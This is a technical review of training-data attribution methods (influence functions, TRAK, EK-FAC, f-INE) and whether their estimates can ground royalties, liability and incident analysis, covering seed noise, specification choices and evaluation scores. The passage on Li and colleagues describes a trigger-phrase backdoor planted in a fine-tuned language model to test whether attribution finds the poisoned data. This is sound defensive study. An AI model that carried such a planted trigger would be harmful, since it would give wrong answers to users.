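# Standards of evidence for using training-data influence estimates in royalties, liability and incident analysis

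## What an influence estimate measures and what is asked of it

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning research that traces an AI model's behaviour to its training data. It produces influence estimates, which score how much a training example, or a group of them, contributed to something the model does. Researchers have mostly used these scores for debugging and for finding mislabelled data, but some now propose using them to decide payment and blame. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) lists royalties for creators and better outside audits among the systems that computationally efficient attribution could make possible. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) starts from the complaint that the people whose writing is used to train language models mostly go without credit or pay.

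### Training, and the experiment behind the score

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on an example and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a language model, the loss on a passage is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually came next. The program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with other examples. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the data are random, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, and sometimes different lists of influential examples.

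The natural way to measure what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. This is called leave-out retraining, and it is the usual reference for judging influence estimates, which predict the result of this retraining without carrying it out. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that measuring every example individually requires one retraining per example, which is impractical for any large dataset.

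That prediction has a right answer only once someone has chosen which behaviour to measure, which change to make to the data and which retraining procedure to use. These choices make up the specification. The difference between the estimate and the exact answer under that specification is approximation error.

### The influence function

The oldest shortcut comes from statistics. Instead of removing an example, it asks what would happen if the example counted very slightly more or less. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

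$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, z for the training example, L for the loss and f for the behaviour in question, for instance the loss on one particular answer (the query).

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the training gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. It converts the pull into a movement, which is small where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data hold the parameters in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor is the query gradient, the sensitivity of the behaviour to each parameter. An example can move the parameters a great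 deal and still score zero if the query doesn't depend on the parameters it moves.

The result is a rate of change per unit of weight. In a dataset of N examples, each one carries weight 1/N, so the predicted effect of removing an example is its influence multiplied by −1/N. When f is a loss, a positive score under this formula means that giving the example more weight would make the answer worse. Choe and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, so their positive scores mark helpful examples. Anyone comparing two experts' figures should first check which sign convention each expert uses.

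A model with a single parameter shows the error the shortcut can introduce. Suppose the data are 2, 4 and 9, and the model is the number that minimises the average of half the squared distance to them, which is their mean, 5. The training gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, and the query gradient is also 1 because the behaviour of interest is the mean itself. The influence of the 9 is therefore 4, and its predicted removal effect is 4 × (−1/3) = −4/3. Removing the 9 actually lowers the mean from 5 to 3, a change of −2.

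| Removed | New mean | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +1/3 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | −4/3 |
| 4 and 9 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The estimate falls short because it assumes that the slope at full weight stays constant as the weight is reduced. If the 9 has weight w and the other values have weight 1, the mean is (6 + 9w)/(2 + w), and its slope is 12/(2 + w)². The slope rises from 4/3 at full weight to 3 at zero weight. As w falls, so does the total weight, and each further reduction changes the mean more.

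The error is mild for single removals, since every estimate is two thirds of the true change and the order is preserved. It is worse for the pair, where the two estimates add up to −1 but the true change is −3. Even the true single changes add up to only −1.5. No per-item score that matches the true single removals can give the right change for this pair by addition, because the effect of removing the 9 depends on whether the 4 is still there.

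Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, show that the shortfall is a general tendency and offer a correction that takes little extra computation. They divide each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share in determining the fit. In the toy case h is 1/3, and −4/3 becomes exactly −2. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the correction would be a negligible tenth of a percent. It still matters in models with about as many parameters as examples, or more, because a single example can change the curvature noticeably. Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted simple classifiers to image, text and audio data and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The plain influence function typically understated the effect, while the corrected version stayed close to it. The same happened when they added one wrongly labelled image to the training data,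 the kind of example an incident investigator would look for.

A deeper problem with large neural networks is that the formula assumes training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. These networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues use a stabilised substitute for the Hessian, so their method instead estimates how the model would respond to the example while a penalty keeps it close to its present parameters and outputs. They acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match the original counterfactual poorly, and they leave open how well the new estimate reflects what happens in training.

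### Families of methods

For a model with billions of parameters, the Hessian has billions of rows and columns, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Many of the differences among current methods come from how they work around this problem.

EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used on models of up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the curvature of each layer separately. It builds the approximation from two much smaller matrices, one from the signals entering the layer and one from the gradients at its output, and then refits the scale of the result.

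**Projected gradients.** TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses every gradient by random projection and works with the compressed versions. LoGra (Choe and colleagues) achieves similar compression with less computation by using the structure of each layer. A developer can store the compressed gradients once and search them for every new query. Cheng and colleagues put the storage for 60 billion training sequences at about a petabyte, which a large laboratory can afford. However, compression reduces accuracy. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the top-ranked example matched exactly in 68% of cases with 1,350 projected dimensions but in only 26% with 450.

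**Similarity scores** compare the training item with the output directly, by shared words, image features or the model's internal activations. They take little compute but don't predict what removing the item would do, which matters more in some cases than in others. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) removed the images that each method ranked highest, retrained an image generator and measured how far its pictures changed compared with random removals. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect separation. On a set of small photographs, similarity by the image model CLIP scored 0.61, against 0.84 for their own gradient method. On a set of captioned photographs, similarity by another image model, DINO, scored 0.73, level with an established gradient method.

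On text, plain word matching, which takes little compute, can find source documents better than influence estimates do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts so that they knew which documents were the source. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to fifty, TRAK's success at finding the right documents fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Word matching stayed strong throughout. The invented names were rare words, which suit word matching very well, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary prose.

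**Unlearning estimates.** Researchers train the model further to make it forget one output, then measure which training examples its loss changes most on. Liu and colleagues found such a method the most accurate of all on the small photographs, at 0.87. The drawback is that every query needs its own round of forgetting.

**Differentiation through training.** *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of the training run to compute exactly how the final behaviour responds to small changes in each example's weight. This removes the need for a Hessian. The resulting estimate of what happens when data is removed is linear, so it becomes less accurate as the share removed grows, and each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. MAGIC aims to estimate single-model attribution, which is how a change in the data would have altered this particular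 model with all the random choices held fixed. Most other methods aim to estimate average attribution, which is the average effect over seeds on models trained by a given procedure.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxicity filtering and fact tracing, found that no method was best on all tasks and that simple baselines were good enough on some.

### The linear datamodeling score

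The measure that most researchers use to grade influence estimates is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues defined. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of one size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence estimates of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction.
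4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and actual outputs, and average it over many queries.

An LDS of 1 means the estimates put the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means they carry no information about the order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that predictions and outputs follow a joint bell curve fairly closely. If they do, an LDS of 0.3 means that, given two random subsets, the estimates rank them correctly by output about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.9, the figure is about 86%. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, TRAK and EK-FAC stayed below 0.4.

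A low score can result from noise in the target as well as from a poor method. If two models trained on the same subset differ because of their seeds, part of the target is noise, which pulls the score towards zero. Vary and colleagues give the reduction factor as 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variation to data variation and R is the number of models averaged per subset. They measured λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.19 for a sentence classifier. On the image task, a perfect predictor of average behaviour would therefore score just under 0.5 with one model per subset and roughly 0.75 with five. On the sentence task, it would score about 0.9 with one. If an expert report gives a score of 0.45 without λ and R, the method could be mediocre or nearly perfect.

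A high LDS does not show that the predicted changes are the right size, because the score compares only their order. In the example of 2, 4 and 9, the first-order estimates rank all the two-number subsets correctly and earn a perfect 1, although every predicted change is a third too small. The score also tests sums of individual estimates, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that such sums can discard joint effects. Random subsets are also a poor substitute for the data at issue in most disputes, which concern one author's catalogue or one contaminated source.

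### Three decisions, three questions

An accountability decision is a decision to pay, blame, sanction or correct someone on the grounds that their data or conduct contributed to an outcome. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single technical solution can serve everyone with a stake in attribution, because their goals vary so much and conflict so often. The same is true of decisions about royalties, liability and incident analysis, since each uses the same influence estimate to answer a different question.

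Dividing royalties requires an influence score for every data supplier and a rule for converting the scores into shares. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes the basic idea, which is to pay suppliers in proportion to their influence on a model's outputs. In the toy example, the three true changes are +1.5, +0.5 and −2, which sum to zero, so the rule must specify whether pulling the result down counts as a contribution. If the scheme pays by size and ignores direction, the shares are 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%. The first-order estimates give exactly the same shares, because an error common to all claimants cancels. Errors that differ between claimants do not cancel, and claimants may try to create them. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), the literature rarely covers participants who manipulate their scores. Wührl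 and colleagues also note that a blanket licence can meet some financial aims without fine-grained attribution.

Assigning liability requires determining whether a particular item led to a particular output from a particular model. Suppose a rule holds a contributor responsible for moving the mean by more than 1.5. The 9 moved it by 2, but the estimate shows 1.33, so an approximation error that was harmless for royalties wrongly clears the contributor. Average attribution is also a poor fit, because the claimant's complaint is about one deployed model, not the typical model a training recipe produces. And if a dataset contains two copies of a song, removing either may change almost nothing, so leave-out retraining would clear both. Courts have their own legal tests for causation and copying, and influence is not equivalent to either. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Sony, warn in their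 ethics statement that attribution scores alone "do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation".

The purpose of incident analysis is to find something to fix, which is not always a data item. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask how a model would have behaved without the updates from one stage of its development, and use the answer to find the stage that introduced a misleading correlation. Rough scores are acceptable in this work because investigators can treat them as leads, then remove the suspect data, retrain or fine-tune, and see whether the fault goes away. A wrong lead wastes some computing time, whereas a wrong royalty or judgment takes money from someone who had no part in choosing the method.

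### Three senses of "standard"

A call for a "standard of evidence" can mean any of three things, and arguments about influence estimates often slide between them.

*Admissibility* is whether the decision-maker may consider the estimate at all, and *weight* is how much the estimate counts if admitted. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence as a whole must be before the decision-maker may act. That evidence may include download logs, licensing records and near-verbatim outputs as well as an influence estimate. Parties to a royalty contract can settle all three in advance by agreeing to be bound by a named method, but parties to a lawsuit mostly cannot. Admissibility rules do not apply to an engineering team investigating a fault.

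Distinguishing these senses prevents two mistakes. The first is excluding an estimate because it could not prove the case alone. An LDS of 0.3 is weak evidence, but it can still strengthen a case that already includes a download log. The second is reading an LDS of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a particular work caused a particular output. The LDS is a correlation measured across many random subsets of the training data and averaged over many queries, so it can be high even when the estimate for one song and one output is badly wrong.

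## Face images: retraining that disagrees across random seeds

Leave-out retraining is a useful reference only if repeating it gives roughly the same answer. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (Briq, Fried and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with different random seeds on image generators trained on faces. The data source ranked most influential usually changed with the seed.

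### Sixty retrained face generators

The generators were trained on about 28,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA-HQ dataset. They use flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture by moving it along a path in small steps. At every point on the path, the network outputs a velocity. The process runs on a compressed numerical code for the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

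Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found such models very stable when images were removed, so they deleted large groups instead of single photographs. They used the image model DINOv2 to sort the faces into 12 clusters by visual similarity, averaging about 2,300 photographs each. For each cluster, they trained five models without it, each with a different seed, for a total of 60 retrained models. They then generated 512 faces with the full model, started every retrained model from the same noise, and measured how far its final code was from the full model's. They counted a cluster as the most influential for a face if removing it produced the largest difference.

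Retraining with two different seeds identified the same cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. The rank correlation between the two seeds' full rankings of the 12 clusters was about 0.15. Approximation error cannot explain the disagreement, because the rankings all come from actual retraining.

Briq and colleagues also tested several cheap methods against the retrained models. One relies on a formula for the velocity that an ideal network would learn from a finite dataset:

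$$v(x,t)=\sum_i w_i(x,t)\,\frac{x_i-x}{1-t}$$

Here x is the current point on the path, t is the time from 0 to 1, and each x_i is a training image. The weights w_i sum to one and are largest for training images close to the current point. Adding up a cluster's weights along the path scores the cluster without any retraining. The real network doesn't follow the formula exactly, since a network that did could only reproduce its training images. The other methods compare gradients, or compare the generated face with each cluster's average face.

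| Method | Same top cluster as one seed | Same top cluster as five-seed average | Rank correlation, one seed | Rank correlation, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient similarity | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Similarity to cluster average (CLIP) | 27.9% | 42.9% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weights from the formula | 29.5% | 48.4% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Similarity to cluster average (DINOv2) | 32.2% | 51.6% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

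The best method's agreement with the reference rose from 32% to 52% when the only change was to average five retrainings for the reference instead of using one.

### A ceiling set by the reference

The best method, a simple comparison of faces, matched a single retraining 32% of the time, while a second retraining matched it only 25% of the time. The comparison can do better because a second retraining adds noise of its own, which the comparison does not.

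The 25% agreement between seeds also limits how accurate any method can be. Suppose cluster k ranks first for a given face with probability p_k across seeds. Two seeds then agree with probability Σp_k². The best possible guess is the most likely cluster, which is right with probability max p_k. With 12 clusters and an average agreement of 25%, that guess is right for at most about 47% of faces on average. Even a perfect estimator of average influence would therefore be marked wrong on more than half the faces if it were graded against one retraining per cluster.

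The rank correlations support the same conclusion. A correlation of 0.15 between seeds means that seed variation in the rankings is about 5.7 times the variation due to the deletions. With that ratio, the noise formula of Vary and colleagues implies that a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of at most roughly 0.39 with one seed and 0.68 with the average of five. The formula also predicts that the best method's correlation should rise from 0.22 with one seed to about 0.39 with five, close to the 0.37 observed. Five seeds are still too few for a stable reference, since two independent five-seed averages would correlate at only about 0.47. Raising that to 0.9 would take around 50 seeds per cluster, or 600 models.

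Vary and colleagues can correct a method's overall score for this noise with as few as two seeds per subset, but the correction doesn't identify which cluster mattered most for a particular face.

A single retraining also exaggerates the top-ranked cluster's lead. With one seed, deleting a random cluster moved a face by 0.59 on the researchers' distance scale, and deleting the top cluster moved it by 0.80. With five seeds averaged, the figures were 0.58 and 0.72, a lead about a third smaller. The largest of 12 noisy numbers is usually large partly by luck, so a scheme that paid the top-ranked source would be paying partly for luck.

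It is uncertain how far this result carries over to other data. Faces resemble one another, and Briq and colleagues say that the dataset lacks diversity, so removing one cluster leaves many similar photographs behind. Clusters of more distinct images, such as cats and lorries, would probably produce steadier rankings. But a royalty claim usually concerns one song or book, which is far less than a twelfth of the data, and the effect of a smaller deletion is harder to distinguish from the same noise. When the researchers defined the clusters with CLIP instead, the best match with a single retraining fell to 19%.

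### Single images and the order of the data

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found similar evidence for single images in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used two datasets small enough to check every pair of training and test images. One had 150 handwritten digits for training and 900 for testing, and the other had 500 small colour photographs for training and 500 for testing. They trained small networks with and without each training image from ten random starts and kept the last five saved versions of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it.

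Their approach is Bayesian because it treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution of models that the same data could have produced. The influence of an image is therefore a random quantity with a mean and a spread. For each pair, they ran a t-test of whether the mean differed from zero by more than the spread would explain. A p-value near zero means that it did, and a large one means that the influence could not be distinguished from noise.

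For exact leave-out retraining, the average p-value was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. A well-calibrated test of pure noise would average 0.5, so these numbers are more useful for comparing conditions than as literal error rates. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the starting weights and varied only how the data was split into batches, the averages dropped to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting weights were the larger source of noise. Bigger networks were less stable. On the digits, with the starting weights still fixed, the average was 0.025 for a two-layer network and 0.786 for a much larger transformer. Pairs with a clear, steady influence were rare but appeared in most experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting influence estimates only for those pairs.

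One of their results suggests that repeatability is not a reliable sign of quality. On the digits, a method based on the angle between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while exact retraining had 0.331. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence, since the method's estimates were steady even though the true values were not. An expert witness who ran the method five times and got five similar rankings would look very convincing despite this problem.

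Most estimators give scores that change from one training run to the next. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice on the same images, swapping only the first two images of one class in the data order. One of the swapped images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. They then trained with several different shuffles and found little overlap between the sets of examples ranked most influential by influence functions, and likewise for TRAK and for TracIn, which adds up how well an example's gradient matches the query's at points throughout training. Under a royalty scheme built on such scores, a supplier's payment would depend partly on where their work fell in the shuffle.

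Noise can also enter after training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, looked at models that learn from their own graded answers, called rollouts. In three runs with identical settings, a score based on gradient direction separated the relevant rollouts from the rest in two runs, and a score based on gradient size did so in a different pair. For one of the trained models, generating a fresh set of answers without any retraining lowered the direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, which reversed the verdict on whether that score could identify the relevant rollouts.

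### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues respond by redefining influence. Training many models with an item and many without it gives two distributions of the same output, such as the loss on one answer. The item is more influential the easier it is to tell, from the output of one further model, whether the item was missing from that model's training data.

The tester can make two mistakes: declaring the item missing when it was there (a false positive, with rate α) and overlooking a real removal (with rate β). Being stricter about one mistake means making more of the other. If the distributions are bell curves of equal width, a single number describes the whole trade-off:

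$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. In this case μ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their width, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. A tester who accepts 5% false positives would catch these shares of real removals from a single model:

| μ | Removals detected at 5% false positives |
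|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |

Averaging over n independently trained models multiplies μ by √n. Using nine models would therefore raise μ from 1 to 3 and detection from 26% to 91%.

When training is very repeatable, μ can be high even if removing an item changes the loss by only a trivial amount each time. This makes μ suitable for judging whether an item made a detectable difference, but a poor basis for splitting money, because suppliers would be paid for how repeatable their effect is as well as how big it is.

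An example in the same work shows why the average effect of removing a data point isn't always enough to decide which point to remove. Removing one point raises a model's accuracy by 0.1% every time. Removing another raises it by 1%, but only with probability 0.1, so both have a mean effect of 0.1%. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first, because removing the second will probably do nothing. A developer who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second, since in ten runs there is a 65% chance of getting the 1% gain at least once.

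This example also raises a difficulty for using μ, which is itself a single number. Panda and colleagues respond with a version of the central limit theorem. Training consists of many similar small steps, and the combined trade-off curve of many such steps approaches the bell-curve form. But the theorem describes a limit, and a real training run might still be far from it, especially for a rare, large effect like the 1% gain.

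Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so f-INE, their algorithm, uses one main training run. At many points during the run, it measures how well the query's gradient matches that of a batch containing the item and that of a batch without it. It subtracts the corresponding measurements from an auxiliary model to remove shared trends, then computes μ from the two sets of results. The method therefore uses variation between steps of one run as a substitute for variation between runs, and experiments have to show how well that works. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds and found that the relative spread of f-INE's scores was 64% lower than that of LESS, a variant of TracIn. This is encouraging but, given the warning from Nguyen and colleagues, not conclusive. f-INE also found more of the poisoned examples they had planted, which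 is more persuasive evidence.

### Keeping the whole distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the difference between the distributions of a model's output with and without an example in the training data. The user chooses how to measure that difference. *Mean influence* is the shift in the average, and *variance influence* is the change in the spread. *Wasserstein influence* is the smallest root-mean-square distance the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If training otherwise always gave the same accuracy, the certain gain of 0.1% and the one-in-ten chance of 1% would have equal mean influence, but their Wasserstein influences would be 0.1 and about 0.32 percentage points.

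The choice of influence measure changes which subsets of the data rank as most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a network predicting the strength of concrete and on a digit classifier. For each, they drew 20 random subsets of the dataset, each missing a tenth of the examples, and trained 50 models on each subset. The top two subsets by mean influence and the top two by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on the digits. For mean and variance influence, the overlaps were 8% and 11%, about what unrelated rankings would give. Some of that mismatch could be sampling error, because 50 models give a variance estimate accurate only to within about 20%.

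Their other main finding is that leave-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They removed single examples from the concrete data and compared the retrained networks' outputs with predictions obtained by differentiating through training. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs because differences between runs hid the effect of removing an example. When they averaged over seeds, the correlation rose towards 90% as the number of seeds reached the hundreds.

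This casts doubt on a pessimistic conclusion that Nguyen and colleagues drew in 2023. They found that no method's average scores correlated with the averages from exact retraining, and took this as a failure of the methods. Ten random starts may have been too few to measure such small effects. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated, because the two experiments used different networks and different methods.

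Retraining with hundreds of seeds is practical for a network that trains in 580 steps, but the compute needed rises quickly for larger models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on GPT-2 small, a small language model by current standards, using 1,024 training passages. Measuring the removal of 50 of them over 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs, far too many to repeat with a frontier model to settle a royalty.

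### The model that exists

A party to a dispute over one deployed model could object to averaging across other models that the same data might have produced, because those models earned no money and harmed no one. Panda and colleagues accept that some uses call for values tied to a specific run, which single-model attribution tries to provide.

However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that even when the deployed model is held fixed, the comparison model, trained without the data, remains ambiguous. Removing an example leaves a gap in a batch. The developer could leave the gap, fill it with something else or move all the later examples up one place, and each choice produces a different model. The experiment with two swapped digits suggests that such details can matter.

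A convention can remove the ambiguity, but it has a drawback. For *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2 from scratch, one for each combination of eight seeds and four conditions. The four runs sharing a seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them each received a different text in one of the batch's 256 rows: a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented one, or random keyboard characters. Training was deterministic, so any later difference between runs sharing a seed came from that row.

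Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, although their test could have missed a small one. Changing one row had still moved the parameters 44% as far as changing the seed does, but it had only 3% of the seed's effect on a test of how compatible two models are. The random characters had about as much effect on that test as the prose did.

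We can measure the exact counterfactual for one model, but it includes side effects that any disturbance to training would have caused, whatever the text said. Repeating the comparison over seeds separates the content's contribution from these side effects. The objection is right about which model is in dispute, but the other seeds are still relevant.

The strength of this objection depends on the decision. A developer and a rights holder who agree on royalties before training cannot know how the seed will turn out, so it is sensible to base the price on average influence. An engineer who removes bad data and retrains will usually use a new seed, and needs to know whether the fault will disappear from the next model. The objection is strongest for liability claims, which concern something one model did. However, retraining under the same conditions as that model requires the seed, the data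 order and the exact software. If the developer has not kept them, the closest substitute that retraining can offer is an average over new seeds, reported with its spread.

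## Rankings that change with the question asked and the approximation used

Two influence rankings of the same data can disagree for reasons other than random seeds. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the methods behind such rankings often estimate different quantities, so they would still disagree if every calculation were exact. Researchers have usually attributed the disagreement to approximation error.

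### Three choices behind every score

Li and colleagues split a specification into the familiar three parts: the behaviour, the change to the data (the *intervention*) and the training process, which can be as little as one further training step. If the number B measures the behaviour, the influence of example k on query q is

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the actual model, θ_k for those of the model that results from the intervention, and 𝔼 for the average over any randomness.

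Every method depends on these three choices, though they are often left unstated. They differ between influence functions, TracIn and leave-out retraining. If two methods share all three choices but rank the data differently, at least one of them has an approximation error. Disagreement between methods whose choices differ is not evidence that either is inaccurate.

### Exact answers that disagree

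Li and colleagues used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, to separate the two causes. This model has a single best setting of its parameters, which a computer can find almost exactly. They trained it on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 queries. They then changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

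| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% | 93% |
| Loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% | 79% |
| Removal and tiny extra weight (0.00001) | 0.980 | 99% | 94% |
| Removal and large extra weight (0.1) | 0.771 | 89% | 59% |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% | 91% |
| One training step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 52% | 38% |

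The logit is the raw score a model gives a label before converting the scores into probabilities, and the hard margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The loss also depends on the other labels' scores. Suppose the correct label scores 2 and the only other label scores 1. A training image that raises both scores to 3 counts as helpful if influence is measured on the logit, but as harmful if it is measured on the loss, because the probability of the correct label falls from 73% to 50%.

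Li and colleagues also prove that any two behaviours that always rise and fall together give identical rankings when influence is computed exactly. Choosing one behaviour over the other therefore doesn't change which example ranks first, but it can change how royalties are divided. Suppose removing one song lowers the probability of an output from 0.5 to 0.25, and removing another lowers it to 0.125. If the scheme divides the money in proportion to the change in loss, the songs earn 33% and 67%. If it uses the change in probability, they earn 40% and 60%, although the order is the same.

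The gap between removal and reweighting is less alarming than it looks. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, giving one image an extra weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of it. Tiny reweightings, by contrast, ranked the images in almost exactly the same order as removal did. But even they agreed with removal on whether an image had raised or lowered the loss in only 78% of cases, which would matter under a rule that paid only for helpful data.

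Curvature explains why a single training step and the inverse-Hessian response show almost no agreement. The single step multiplies the training gradient by the query gradient, while the inverse-Hessian response also divides by the curvature in each direction. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and a query gradient of (1, 1). Example X has a training gradient of (1, 0.05) and example Y has one of (0.5, 0.2). Ignoring the sign and step size, which are the same for both, a single step gives X a score of 1.05 and Y a score of 0.7. Dividing by curvature changes the scores to 6 and 20.5, so Y ranks first.

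Li and colleagues then held the specification fixed to isolate approximation error. They compared the first-order estimate of a training step with the exact result for step sizes from 0.01 to 1. Agreement fell as the step grew when the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, but stayed high for the logit, which is linear in the parameters in logistic regression. The inverse-Hessian estimate also became less accurate as the extra weight grew.

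Repeating the comparisons on a small neural network trained on colour photographs gave similar results for behaviour and training process. Removal and reweighting, however, gave unrelated rankings, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06. This result calls for caution because the two agreed on the direction of the effect in only 5% to 11% of cases, far below the 50% expected of unrelated scores. A likely explanation is that the network had not finished training, so any further optimisation moved it the same way regardless of what was done to the example.

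### The choice of behaviour in language models

Exact answers can't feasibly be computed for a language model, so Li and colleagues planted faults in the training data and checked which specifications found them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. In 500 of these the answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation belonged to a different question. They scored each ranking on how well it found a given fault, with 1 meaning that all the examples with that fault came first and about 0.1 meaning that the order was random.

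When the behaviour was the logit or margin of the final answer, the methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where a simple gradient comparison scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer margin.

In another test, the model learned to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The training data held 500 poisoned examples that taught this fault, and 500 harmless ones with the same trigger in another context. Li and colleagues removed the 500 examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained. These are the results for TracIn:

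| Behaviour used for the ranking | Poisoned examples found | Planted wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 11% | 80% |
| Loss on the whole response | 50% | 56% |
| Answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| Answer logit | 84% | 5% |
| (All poisoned examples removed) | 100% | 5% |

Before any removal, the model gave the planted answer 81% of the time. Removing examples ranked by the answer margin eliminated the fault, even though the ranking missed a quarter of the poisoned examples. An engineer fixing the model could stop there, but someone assigning blame for individual examples would have overlooked that quarter.

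The method mattered as well as the behaviour. With the same answer logit, three other gradient methods found only about a fifth of the poison, and the fault remained. The best behaviour also varied by method. When Li and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered that of an inverse-Hessian method from 0.54 to 0.42. They could tell which combination worked because they had planted the faults, but an investigator of a real incident doesn't know in advance which data are faulty.

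### The dispute over fragile influence functions

The debate over what influence functions estimate began with *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), which tested them on networks ranging from small digit classifiers to large image models. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. Accuracy also depended on the test image and on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps parameters small.

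These results left open whether the estimates or the tests were at fault. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the measures used to validate influence functions. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 paper traced part of the apparent fragility to the design of the evaluation.

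A more far-reaching reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the gap between an influence estimate and leave-out retraining into five parts:

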